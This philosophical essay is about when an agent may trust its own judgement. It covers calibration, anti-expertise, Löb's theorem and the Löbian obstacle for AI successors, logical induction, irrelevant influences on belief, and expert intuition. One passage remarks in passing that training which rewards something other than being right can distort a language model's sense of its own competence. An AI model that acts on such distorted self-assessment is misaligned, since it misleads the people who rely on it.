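The calibration rules avoid this problem because they set her confidence in each answer using an estimate of her reliability that doesn't depend on the answer. Under White's guess calibration, she is 0.5 confident in each of her twenty answers, so she expects ten to be right. That is the 50% she started with, and she can't raise it by doing more calculations. Sliwa and Horowitz's evidential calibration also keeps her at 0.5, and Roush's rule sets her confidence to whatever success rate her calibration curve shows. However, none of these rules provides the estimate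 itself, and she needs somebody to mark her answers to get it.

### Thinking oneself a bad judge

An honest check may show that someone is usually wrong. For example, an investor's shares might tend to fall when she expects them to rise, and to rise when she doesn't. Her friends could make money by betting against her, but she would find it hard to agree with them about any particular share.

Roy Sorensen calls a person an **anti-expert** about a claim p if either she believes p and p is false, or she doesn't believe p and p is true. Suppose the investor is consistent, draws obvious conclusions and knows what she believes. Then she can't believe that she is an anti-expert about p:

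1. Suppose she believes p, and knows that she does. If she thought she was an anti-expert about p, she would have to conclude that p is false, which contradicts her belief.
2. Suppose she doesn't believe p, and knows that she doesn't. If she thought she was an anti-expert about p, she would have to conclude that p is true, and so she would believe it after all.

Andy Egan and Elga extended this result to degrees of belief and to people whose knowledge of their own beliefs is good but imperfect. Suppose the investor is 99.5% confident that a share will rise, and knows that she is this confident. She is wrong only if the share doesn't rise, and she gives that a 0.5% chance. So she can't coherently say there is a 5% chance she is wrong. Someone who says "I'm certain, but I could easily be mistaken" must be exaggerating in one half of the sentence.

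Egan and Elga conclude that the investor should change her beliefs about shares until she no longer has reason to think she is an anti-expert. If she becomes 50% confident that each share will rise, her friends can't profit by betting against her.

Roush objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this leaves her without a reason to change, because she has nothing to correct if she gives no credence to being unreliable and is incoherent if she gives it some. Egan and Elga say that she should believe she *has been* an anti-expert, but Roush replies that a fault in her past self doesn't give her a reason to revise what she believes now. Egan and Elga also discuss a teacher who is losing his memory. If he is 90% sure that a student's name is Sarah, he will respond more strongly to hearing someone call her Kate than if he were 99% sure. Roush accepts this but points out that it doesn't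 explain why his failing memory should lower his confidence from 99% to 90%.

Roush makes the same complaint about a principle called **synchronic reflection**. Where P is the agent's present credence, it requires that:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

Supposing that you are now 80% confident of something, you should be 80% confident of it. Christensen calls this principle self-respect. An agent satisfies it if she is coherent and certain of her own credences. If she is already certain that her credence in q is x, supposing that it is x doesn't change it. The principle is more plausible than Bas van Fraassen's original version, which concerned future credences. Ulysses, for example, knew that the Sirens would enchant him, so he had good reason not to adopt the opinions he expected to have when he heard them.

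The medical resident who has been awake for 36 hours apparently has to violate the principle. He is 90% confident in his diagnosis, but he thinks the probability that he is right, given that confidence, is below 90%. He can't think this if he is coherent and knows his own mind. He also can't lower his confidence by taking account of how confident he is, because he already knew that. Roush concludes that this model leaves no room for a rational person to doubt herself and then resolve the doubt.

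That is a serious objection to the model, but a self-doubter can think about more than his own credence. The resident can distinguish his own confidence from that of a perfectly rational person in his situation. He can coherently be 90% confident while suspecting that such a person would be only 70% confident. If he then learns that 70% is right, he can move to it by ordinary conditionalization. Roush acknowledges that this approach makes self-doubt coherent, though it doesn't tell the resident how to find the right figure. As the unmarked clock example showed, even a perfectly rational person may be unsure what that figure is.

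If we treat Roush's calibration rule as a rule for changing one's mind, it also allows self-doubt to change how confident one is. The overconfident witness can't coherently stay at 0.9 once she knows both her credence and her success rate, but she can move to 0.7.

### Methods that recommend themselves

The anti-expert proof concerns single claims, but people can more easily doubt their general way of forming beliefs. Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?* gives the example of two people who take the same test and score 80% and 90%. The one who scored 80% can accept that the other's methods are better and still stand by each of his own answers, because he doesn't know which ones are wrong.

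We can use a method of forming beliefs to estimate how accurate various methods are, including itself. In 1971, David Lewis called a method **immodest** if it ranks first by its own estimates, and argued that we can't fully trust any method that doesn't. He compared such a method to a consumer magazine whose editors review all the consumer magazines, recommend a rival and rate their own as unacceptable. Nobody could completely trust that magazine, because anyone who did should take its advice and switch to the rival. Elga relied on Lewis's argument when he exempted his view about disagreement from its own advice.

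It is easy to be immodest, however. Take the scoring rule that squares the gap between a person's confidence and the truth. If her credence in a claim is c, the penalty she expects for a credence of x is:

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x²

This expected penalty is smallest when x = c, so she expects her own credence, whatever it is, to do better than any other. A pilot who is 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel expects a penalty of about 0.01, and thinks that dropping to 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. A pilot who has miscalculated and is 0.99 confident of the wrong answer expects the same penalties. Yet half the pilots at that altitude are wrong, so on average they do far worse than they expect.

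The healer who diagnoses by dreaming can also pass Lewis's test, since she dreams that dreams are reliable. We have a reason not to trust a method completely if it fails the test, but we learn very little if it passes, because so many terrible methods also pass.

Daoust argues that a reasonable person's methods may sometimes fail. He imagines a permanent jury of 99 people who hear the same evidence and vote without discussing it. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time. One juror, Nicolas, knows all this. He also knows how the others think, so he could work out what each would conclude and adopt the majority view. But at five minutes per juror, that would take more than eight hours.

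Nicolas should keep his own way of judging, because the jury is reliable only if its members use their own judgement. He also shouldn't spend eight hours imitating everyone else when he will soon hear the verdict. Daoust concludes that Nicolas may keep using his own standards even though he knows better ones are available. If Nicolas were alone on a desert island, nobody would bring him a better answer later, so he would have more reason to use the most accurate method himself, even if it took a week.

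This is a good objection to requiring people to think that each of their standards is the best available. Lewis could still reply that Nicolas's overall method is to use his own standards until the verdict arrives and then accept the verdict. Nicolas does think this is the best method he can reasonably use. The example also depends on the jurors making independent mistakes. If they had all learned to judge witnesses from the same misleading television drama, 99 votes might be little better evidence than one.

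### The limit on proving one's own soundness

A mathematical theory that contains basic arithmetic can also express statements about what it proves. Kurt Gödel showed how to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Call such a theory T, and write □P for "T proves P". If T could vouch for itself, it would prove □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") for every P. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't, unless it is inconsistent:

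*Löb's theorem:* if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

So T proves "if I prove P, then P" only for the statements it already proves. The proof uses three facts about T. If T proves A, then it also proves □A. T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B. And T proves □A → □□A. Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Gödel's technique gives us a sentence S that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves S, then P". Then:

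1. T proves S → (□S → P), from the definition of S.
2. By the first two facts, T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. By the third fact, T proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □P.
4. Since T also proves □P → P, it proves □S → P.
5. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S, and therefore □S.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. So if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

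Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives no reason to think that arithmetic is unreliable. A theory's proof of its own consistency wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that it is consistent. Here too, an unreliable source can support its own reliability, and among the theories the theorem covers, only inconsistent ones can prove their own consistency.

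### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that Löb's theorem causes trouble for an artificial agent that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. Such an agent might consider building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The point of the successor is to find good actions the first agent can't foresee, so the first agent can't check them one by one. It has to prove in general that any action the successor proves to be good is good. If both agents use the same theory, then by Löb's theorem, the first can prove this only for actions it could already prove were good.

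*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains the consequence, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle. A machine can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own, so each generation can prove less than the one before. A machine that wants to rewrite its own program has the same problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine can't even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. That paper suggests one way out: let the successor prove theorems but not act on them. The first machine can then decide what to do, but it loses much of the benefit of having a successor.

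*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects to expecting so much from proof. To prove anything about the world, the machine has to assume how likely various observations are and how far it can rely on its memory. These assumptions might be wrong, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection seems right about predictions, such as whether a bridge will hold. It matters less when the machine is checking whether a new program follows the same rules as the old one, because that is a question about mathematics.

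The obstacle also affects standard models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics widely used in philosophy, computer science and game theory become inconsistent if agents can form sentences like S above about their own beliefs. One of these logics assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this about itself. By Löb's argument, the agent would then know everything, including falsehoods. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem.

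### What logical induction secures instead

People trust their reasoning without proving that it is always right, and they think it is right most of the time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes an idealised reasoner that does something similar. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it thinks for longer. For example, it might give a 10% chance that some distant digit of π is a 7 until it has time to calculate the digit.

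Garrabrant and colleagues define what makes these probabilities reasonable by treating them as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 10% means the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 10 cents. The reasoner is a **logical inductor** if no trading strategy that a computer could carry out efficiently would make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such reasoners are possible and come to trust their own future judgement in a specific sense.

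A logical inductor eventually has the same credence in a statement today as it expects, on average, to have later. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on the same theory, explains that the inductor won't think a number is low while expecting to learn tomorrow that it is high. But a reasoner can meet this condition without trusting its future self at all. Suppose it is 50% confident of a statement and expects to calculate the answer tomorrow, then go mad and believe the opposite. It expects to become certain of the statement if it is false, and certain that it is false if it is true. Its expected future credence is still 50%, the same as its credence today.

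A natural way to express trust is that, if the reasoner learned that its later credence in a statement φ would be above p, its present credence should be at least p:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

This resembles Dorst's principle, but it concerns the reasoner's later credence rather than the credence its evidence warrants. It fails for a sentence like "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.8". If the reasoner learned that its later credence would be above 0.8, it would know the sentence was false, so its present credence should be close to 0.

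Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by blurring the threshold. In place of a sharp fact about whether the later credence is above p, they use a quantity, Ind, that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the credence passes p. Leaving out some technical conditions, they prove that:

E_now[1(φ) × Ind(P_later(φ) > p)] ≳ p × E_now[Ind(P_later(φ) > p)]

Here E_now is the reasoner's present expectation, and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero over time". Roughly, when the reasoner supposes that it will later be more than 80% confident of something, without being told exactly how confident, it should now be at least 80% confident of it. For the paradoxical sentence, the reasoner's credence approaches 0.8, so close to the threshold that the reasoner can't tell which side its credence will be on.

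Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this form of self-trust because the reasoner doesn't claim to prove that its later beliefs will all be true. It is also better founded than the healer's confidence in her dreams. Garrabrant and colleagues derive the reasoner's self-trust from the requirement that nobody can exploit it indefinitely, and they show that the same requirement makes it well calibrated in the long run.

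But the long run may be very long. They acknowledge that their reasoner uses its resources inefficiently and that they can set only loose bounds on how quickly it improves. At first, its beliefs can be almost anything, so one could not conclude from its self-trust on a particular day that its judgements that day were any good.

### Later results on self-modifying agents

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They study agents that choose whatever action they would have wanted to commit to in advance, and note Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

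Such an agent may still fail to trust itself. Suppose an experimenter asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it considers one press at a time and expects to press red on the other turn, it should press red on this one too. It then gets $5 instead of $10 because, like James's climber, it didn't trust itself to do better.

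Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that the agent doesn't fall into traps of this kind. One of their theorems assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". A more satisfying theorem assumes that the agent knows how it makes decisions but not what it will decide. Even then, the agent needs to know how valuable its best future action will be before it knows what that action is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They present these results as sketches. A realistic version would need a better account of how agents reason when they haven't had time to work everything out.

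A more practical approach is to require a proof for every change a program makes to itself. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that people can then establish facts about the whole system despite the changes. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because anyone can check a particular proof without first showing that every possible proof has a true conclusion. People still have to rely on the program that checks the proofs, but they can test it with proofs in which somebody else has planted mistakes.

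## Whether the way an agent was formed should shake its confidence

A person deciding how far to trust herself can check her answers and also ask how she came by her opinions and abilities. The philosopher G. A. Cohen asked this about himself and was disturbed by what he found. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and sentences true because of how the world is, such as "Some bachelors live in Leeds". Students at both universities knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction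 because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction sound.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls a factor an **irrelevant influence** on a belief if it affected the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. For example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have influenced her views on gay rights without bearing on their truth, but it does bear on the truth of a friend's belief about where she was born.

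Some influences that look irrelevant are harmless. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that he would not believe that David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy, even though his education has nothing to do with Hume's date of birth. Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, handles this example by defining irrelevant factors more narrowly, so that they must also have no bearing on whether the person has evidence for the belief. Studying philosophy gave White evidence about Hume. But Oxford apparently gave Cohen no argument that he would have missed at Harvard, so Cohen's worry remains.

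### Whether origins matter in themselves

White argues that discoveries like Cohen's undermine a belief only when they bring ordinary evidence of error. In Cohen's case, the evidence is that other intelligent philosophers disagree with him. To support this, White compares a disagreement in which the people on each side are a random mixture with one in which the people on one side share a background that the others lack. He thinks each person has the same reason for doubt in both cases.

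Arithmetic seems to support him. If 500 of 1,000 philosophers accept the distinction and 500 reject it, half are wrong, wherever they studied.

But the pattern does matter if the numbers are uneven. If 700 people accept the distinction and all of them went to Oxford, while the other 300 went to Harvard, the majority may show only that Oxford admitted more students. The pattern also affects what Cohen can do about a possible mistake. He could probably find a slip in arithmetic by doing the sum again, but a habit of thought he picked up from his teachers would affect his second look as much as his first.

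Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, adds that when opinion follows background, people on *both* sides have probably reasoned badly, whereas a random division of opinion suggests at most that one side has made a mistake. Students want to fit in and don't want their professors to think them obtuse, so they may unknowingly look harder for arguments that support the local view.

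White also considers a version of the story in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White agrees that this should trouble Cohen, but thinks the trouble still comes from disagreement, since the imaginary students would be clever people with the same evidence. Vavova replies that a belief can have a bad origin even when nobody disagrees with it. For example, if a dictator had brainwashed an entire country, the lack of dissent would not be reassuring.

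The two are closer than this exchange suggests. Both think a belief's origin matters only as evidence of a mistake, but they differ over whether such evidence always comes from disagreement. Vavova has the better case on this point, because if you learned that a hypnotist had made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it without first asking what anyone else thinks.

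### Two principles about independent reasons

Vavova uses an example to examine when a belief's origin is evidence of a mistake. A woman in an experiment is shown a short video and then data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people. She finds the data compelling and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then she gets an email explaining that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data, and that the experimenters can't tell her which video she saw.

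Suppose that people who saw the ordinary video interpret such data correctly 90% of the time, and people who saw the hidden cues do so 50% of the time. Her expected reliability is then (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.7. Under the independence principle, she can't dismiss the email by arguing that pet therapy clearly works, so she must have been lucky. The experimenter also believes that pet therapy works and could conceivably have been tricked in the same way, but she has no reason to think she was, so she can keep her confidence.

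Vavova bases a principle on this difference:

Under the *Good Independent Reason Principle*, if you have good reason to think you are wrong about a claim, and that reason doesn't depend on the claim or your grounds for it, you should revise your confidence as much as that reason requires, as far as you can.

She uses "mistaken" broadly, to include being irrational, overconfident or unreliable as well as being wrong. She contrasts her principle with a stricter one:

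*No Independent Reason Principle:* if you lack good independent reason to think that you are reliable about such claims, reduce your confidence accordingly.

The stricter principle leads to scepticism, even though it sounds like ordinary caution. As Alston argued, people can't test their senses without using them, so nobody has an independent reason to think their senses are reliable. The stricter principle would therefore require people to lose confidence in their senses, and so in everything they have learned by using them. The same goes for memory and reasoning. Vavova's principle doesn't have this result, because someone who sets aside everything they have learned from their senses has no reason to think their senses mislead them either.

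White concludes from the threat of scepticism that people must sometimes be entitled to endorse their own reasoning from within. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) gives the example of Fred, whose parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal and a conservative neighbourhood. Fred realises that if the coin had landed the other way, he would have had quite different politics with essentially the same evidence. If he keeps his views, he has to think he was lucky. Vavova says White and Elga consider only the stricter kind of principle. If her weaker one is right, people can avoid scepticism without responding to every reason for doubt by assuming they were lucky.

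Vavova's principle still counts against Cohen. Even after his years at Oxford, he thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. But their graduates disagree, so if the question has a right answer, at least one university is leading its students to the wrong one. He has no independent reason to think that it is Harvard, so he should become less confident. He would have such a reason if he had learned in a psychology course that students tend to follow charismatic teachers, and knew that W. V. Quine at Harvard was charismatic while A. J. Ayer at Oxford was boring. She made up these details as an illustration.

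A troubling consequence of the principle is that the more completely an upbringing has shaped someone's outlook, the less she is required to revise. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left to judge by, so her principle does not require him to revise anything. Children whose sect taught them what counts as evidence would have less reason under the principle to revise their beliefs than children whose parents only told them how to vote. Vavova accepts this because she thinks a person can't evaluate evidence of error without taking something for granted. In practice, few people would be left with nothing to judge by. Even members of a sect usually know how people in other sects came to their beliefs, and that may be enough to make them question their own.

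### What a doubter can go back to

Someone lowering their confidence in a belief needs to know how far to lower it. The pilot who learned that she might be short of oxygen could go back to the confidence she had before she read her gauges. Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, examines whether people who doubt their reasoning can always do something similar. She considers both the pilot and people who are told that they are atheists only because atheists raised them.

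Going back is straightforward when the doubt concerns eyesight. Suppose a woman is 80% confident that the wall in the next room is red. She goes in, and it looks red. If her eyes are right with probability r, whatever the colour of the wall, then by Bayes' theorem her new credence should be:

P(red | looks red) = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r))

If r is 0.9, her credence rises to about 0.97. If she then learns that her colour vision is no better than a coin toss, r is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, her starting credence. This discovery removes only the support she got from her eyes, so the rest of her evidence counts as much as it did before.

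It would be natural to treat the pilot's reasoning in the same way, as an instrument that tells her what her gauges support. But Schoenfield shows that this leads to a contradiction:

1. If the bad news should leave the pilot undecided about whether the gauges support "enough fuel", she must have been undecided about this before she reasoned.
2. Someone who thinks the gauges are equally likely to warrant a credence of 0.99 or 0.01 should have a credence of (0.5 × 0.99) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.5.
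3. So the gauges on their own support neither answer.
4. But her reasoning told her that they do support one. If she has followed the argument so far, she must think that her reasoning was wrong even before she hears about the oxygen.

The trouble is that "rational" here both describes what the instrument measures and supplies the rules for using it. Schoenfield suggests instead that a person can have both an instantaneous credence, which she would report if asked on the spot, and a reflective credence, which she would reach after careful thought. Before she does the sum, the pilot has no instantaneous opinion about what the gauges show, but she treats her reflective opinion as an expert's and adopts it once she has worked it out. When she learns about the oxygen, she stops treating the result as an expert's and goes back to having no opinion. She never has to doubt what rationality requires.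 Schoenfield presents this account as a sketch, and it describes what people do when they doubt themselves without showing that an ideal reasoner would do the same.

The sketch fits Cohen fairly well if he had no opinion about the distinction before graduate school. It is harder to apply to someone who grew up in a religion, because she may have no earlier opinion to go back to. She has to ask instead what a person with her evidence but a different childhood would think, and she may find that person hard to imagine.

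Vavova reports that Schoenfield approached Cohen's case differently in earlier work. Schoenfield argued that some evidence permits more than one rational conclusion, and that people generally needn't worry about irrelevant influences in such cases, because they would have been rational either way. But she thought Cohen might still have cause for concern, since his education could have led him to reason in ways that conflict with his own standards.

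### Inherited faith, evolved morals and convenient politics

Suppose a Catholic woman realises that she would probably be a Hindu if Hindus in Delhi had brought her up. Under the stricter principle, she must find a reason to trust her religious judgement that does not depend on that judgement. If she learned from her parents how to read scripture, consult her conscience and interpret religious experiences, she may not be able to find one. An atheist whose parents taught him that such experiences are not evidence may have the same difficulty.

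Under Vavova's principle, she should consider what she knows about how children acquire a religion. If nearly all of them adopt their parents' religion, and the religions contradict one another, then this way of forming beliefs must often lead to false ones. That gives her a good independent reason to be less confident, unless she can show, without assuming that her own community's teachings are true, that it is better placed than others. The reason doesn't apply to everything her parents taught her. They also taught her that fire burns, but parents in Delhi teach this too, and she has had many chances to test it.

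Evolution raises a similar doubt about moral judgement, even if it gave people reliable eyesight. Natural selection favoured parents who felt obliged to look after their children, and these parents would have left more descendants whether or not the obligation was real. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) uses this against the view that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. If selection had nothing to do with those truths, it could have led people to them only by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative is that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths. Street thinks this scientific hypothesis explains less than the simpler one that parents who care for their children leave more descendants.

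The worry about evolution, unlike Cohen's, doesn't require anyone to imagine having different opinions. Vavova notes that if evolution had taken a different course, it might have gone no further than slugs, and nobody would have existed to disagree with us.

Under the stricter principle, people would have to give up moral judgement altogether, since they can't show that it is reliable without making moral judgements. Under Vavova's principle, the result depends on how much is in doubt. If people set aside every moral belief, they can't tell whether evolution misled them, because they no longer have any idea what the moral truth is like. If they doubt only some of their moral beliefs, they can check those against the rest. For example, most people feel a much stronger duty to a child drowning in front of them than to one dying of hunger abroad. They have some reason to distrust this feeling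 if they believe that distance cannot matter in itself and know that early humans gained nothing by caring about strangers they would never meet. Street could reply that the beliefs used for checking have the same suspect origin. Vavova's principle doesn't resolve this objection, since it implies only that a doubt this general is not the ordinary kind of evidence.

Beliefs that suit the believer's interests are easier to assess. Worsnip describes Connor, a billionaire who has studied the arguments and sincerely concluded that income tax is theft. He also describes Amy, a conservative Supreme Court justice who says that she puts her politics aside and follows the plain original meaning of the law, which keeps turning out to favour conservative rulings. Psychologists have found that people often engage in **motivated reasoning**, in which a wish to believe something affects how they look for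 evidence and weigh it. They usually don't notice, so to them it feels like following the evidence. Worsnip argues:

1. If a belief suits someone's interests, this is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
2. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is some evidence that the belief is irrational.
3. People should become less confident in a belief when they get evidence that it is irrational.
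4. So people should become less confident in a belief when they realise that it suits their interests.

A repeated pattern is much stronger evidence of bias. Suppose an unbiased reading of the law would favour conservatives in half of Amy's cases. The chance that it would favour them ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If she were biased enough to reach a conservative conclusion 95% of the time, the chance of ten in a row would be about 60%.

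Worsnip grants that motivated reasoners sometimes believe what their evidence supports. For example, someone can look only for favourable evidence and then draw the right conclusion from it. But she can't tell from the inside whether this has happened, so learning about the motive should still affect her confidence. Worsnip expects defenders of the steadfast view to reject the third step and say that Connor should keep his belief if and only if the arguments support it. Connor already thinks they do, so this is little help to him. Vavova's principle supports Worsnip's conclusion here, since anyone can see that the belief suits a billionaire without first deciding whether income tax is theft. The same goes for a poor man who believes that the rich should pay more.

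A high opinion of one's own skill is also very convenient. Several of the studies of motivated reasoning that Worsnip cites are about people's views of their own abilities and traits. A surgeon who thinks she is excellent therefore has some reason to doubt it before she looks at any of her results, though a good record could easily outweigh that reason.

### A reason to look again

A belief's worrying origin may not be reason enough to give the belief up, but it may still be worth investigating. Philosophers call information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief a **defeater**, and most have asked whether discoveries like Cohen's are defeaters. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that such discoveries sometimes give a person reason to *do* something instead.

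In his main example, Silvia, a historian of medicine, finds documents showing that the Soviets contained an outbreak of plague in the 1930s. A friend points out that Silvia's father was a prominent communist, so she may be too ready to believe the documents. Silvia has never been political, and the remark hardly requires her to abandon her conclusion, but she can't quite ignore it.

To explain what she should do, Yarandi describes another historian, Jane, who spends two months in a library and concludes that Catherine the Great sang Homer's poems in the bath. Jane then hears that somebody has replaced documents with forgeries in one of the city's 800 or so libraries. The chance that it was her library is tiny, so she may keep her belief, but she now has a reason to call and ask. When she learns that more than 90% of the historical documents in her library were forged, she has to give up the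 belief. The event is the same throughout, but she now knows more about it.

Silvia could likewise try to find out how much her childhood has affected her judgement, perhaps by taking psychological tests. If she learned nothing useful from them, she could look for more documents, or show the ones she has to historians who had a different upbringing. A belief with a bad origin can still be trustworthy if the person who holds it has enough evidence. Yarandi imagines Dan, who rejected the view that the sun goes round the earth partly because his abusive father held it. Dan now has a doctorate in astronomy, so his feelings about his father are no longer a reason to doubt his conclusion.

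Yarandi thinks that reasons of this kind make an inquiry advisable but not required. If Jane has lost interest in Catherine the Great, she does nothing wrong by not phoning. This is plausible for a private opinion, but a surgeon who learns that her old supervisor passed every trainee should investigate, because patients will depend on her. Yarandi allows that a professional role may require more of a person.

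The contrast with defeaters is also less sharp if confidence comes in degrees. A 1 in 800 chance of forgery should make Jane very slightly less confident, so the news is a weak defeater as well as a reason to phone. Yarandi is open to this. His proposal is still useful because someone who knows only that an origin is worrying can usually learn more by investigating it than by trying to calculate how worried to be.

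### Histories that support self-trust

A person's history can also give her reason to trust herself. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when skilled people can rely on judgements they make without deliberate reasoning. The two had begun with opposite views, and Klein admired the intuitions of fire commanders. One commander took his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire and felt that something was wrong, because the living room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed from a fire in the basement.

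Kahneman was more sceptical. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had watched groups of candidates for officer training tackle an obstacle course and predicted which of them would do well. He and his colleagues felt sure of their predictions. Reports from the training school showed that these were little better than guesses, but he and his colleagues felt just as sure of their predictions for the next group.

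Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough that the cues a person can observe are reliably connected to what happens.
2. The person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn these connections.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Even good poker players often lose a hand, but people can learn to play well because the odds are stable.

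Chess players meet both conditions, since the rules never change and a bad move usually brings trouble within minutes. Anaesthetists do well too, because a patient's breathing and blood pressure respond quickly to what they do. People who pick individual shares or forecast politics many years ahead fail the first condition. They can learn so little from the available cues that decades of practice won't help. Radiologists often have a problem with the second. Fractures and tumours leave regular traces on a scan, but a radiologist may never hear whether her reading was correct.

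Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people.

One person can also meet the conditions for only part of her job. A heart surgeon sees at once whether a stitch is leaking, so she can learn to trust her sense of when a stitch will hold. But a graft may close up months later, when the patient is under another doctor's care. Unless somebody tells her, she could spend years without learning which of her grafts last.

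Kahneman and Klein emphasise that strong confidence is not a sign that the conditions for reliable intuition hold. A person has to examine her surroundings and training instead, which she can do without relying on the intuitions in question. This examination is only a starting point, because good training makes skill possible without guaranteeing that a particular trainee acquired it. It is most useful to someone with little track record of her own. A new anaesthetist has better reason than a new stock-picker to expect her hunches to become reliable.

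The two conditions also help explain Cohen's trouble. No experiment shows a philosophy student whether the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound. His feedback comes from teachers and fellow students, so he can most easily learn to agree with them. Training that rewards something other than being right can distort any learner's sense of its own competence in this way, including a language model's.

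### Flattery and deference

A person's history shapes her self-regard as well as her opinions and skills. The wife in Benson's example lost her sense of being worthy to answer for herself because a respected doctor misdiagnosed her, but an upbringing can have less obvious effects. Suppose Leo's parents praised everything he did, and he now feels sure that he can run the family hotel. They taught his sister Ruth to leave business to men. She lets Leo make all the decisions, including those about her own share of the money, and she thinks this is right.

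Philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes are a person's own. According to structural accounts of autonomy, this depends on how her attitudes fit together now. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), argued that people act freely when they are moved by desires that they want to be moved by. Ruth wants to defer to Leo, and she also wants to be the sort of woman who defers. On this account, her deference is fully her own, and so is Leo's self-assurance if he is content to act on it, regardless of how either of them came to be this way.

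In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele uses an example to argue that history matters. Ann is a very hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, heartily approves of her devotion. The two now have the same values, arranged in the same way, so a structural account must treat them alike. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to evaluate and control her values, and she can't now get rid of the ones they gave her.

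On Mele's account, Leo's confidence is probably his own. Flattery gave him misleading evidence, but he could have weighed it, and he could still change his mind. Ruth's case is harder because a small child can't yet evaluate much, so her parents had little to bypass. But if they were still punishing her at sixteen for asking about the business, they were blocking an ability she had by then. It also matters whether she could stop deferring if she tried.

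In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman's test is whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to that process. She must be thinking rationally, without self-deception, and free of influences that prevent her from examining herself. (Allen's theory of free action, which he defended against Benson, is of the same kind.) Leo might well object if he learned that his parents would have praised anything. Ruth may approve of her upbringing, but it taught her that deference is a virtue, so her approval doesn't show much. Christman's ban on influences that prevent self-examination is supposed to deal with this problem, but it is hard to apply to Ruth because nobody can say what she would think of her childhood if she judged it by standards she hadn't acquired there.

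Elga offers some support for the structural side. According to the blog Rationally Speaking (2013), he argues that a suspicious origin is not enough reason by itself to reconsider a preference. People should reconsider one only if they have rational grounds, such as a conflict with another preference that matters more to them. For example, someone may like the idea of wearing flashy clothes now and then but hate being embarrassed in front of friends. Elga thinks people distrust preferences with suspicious origins because such preferences often have a problem of this kind. If Ruth also wants to leave her daughter some money, and Leo is losing that money, she has a reason to reconsider her deference whatever its origin.

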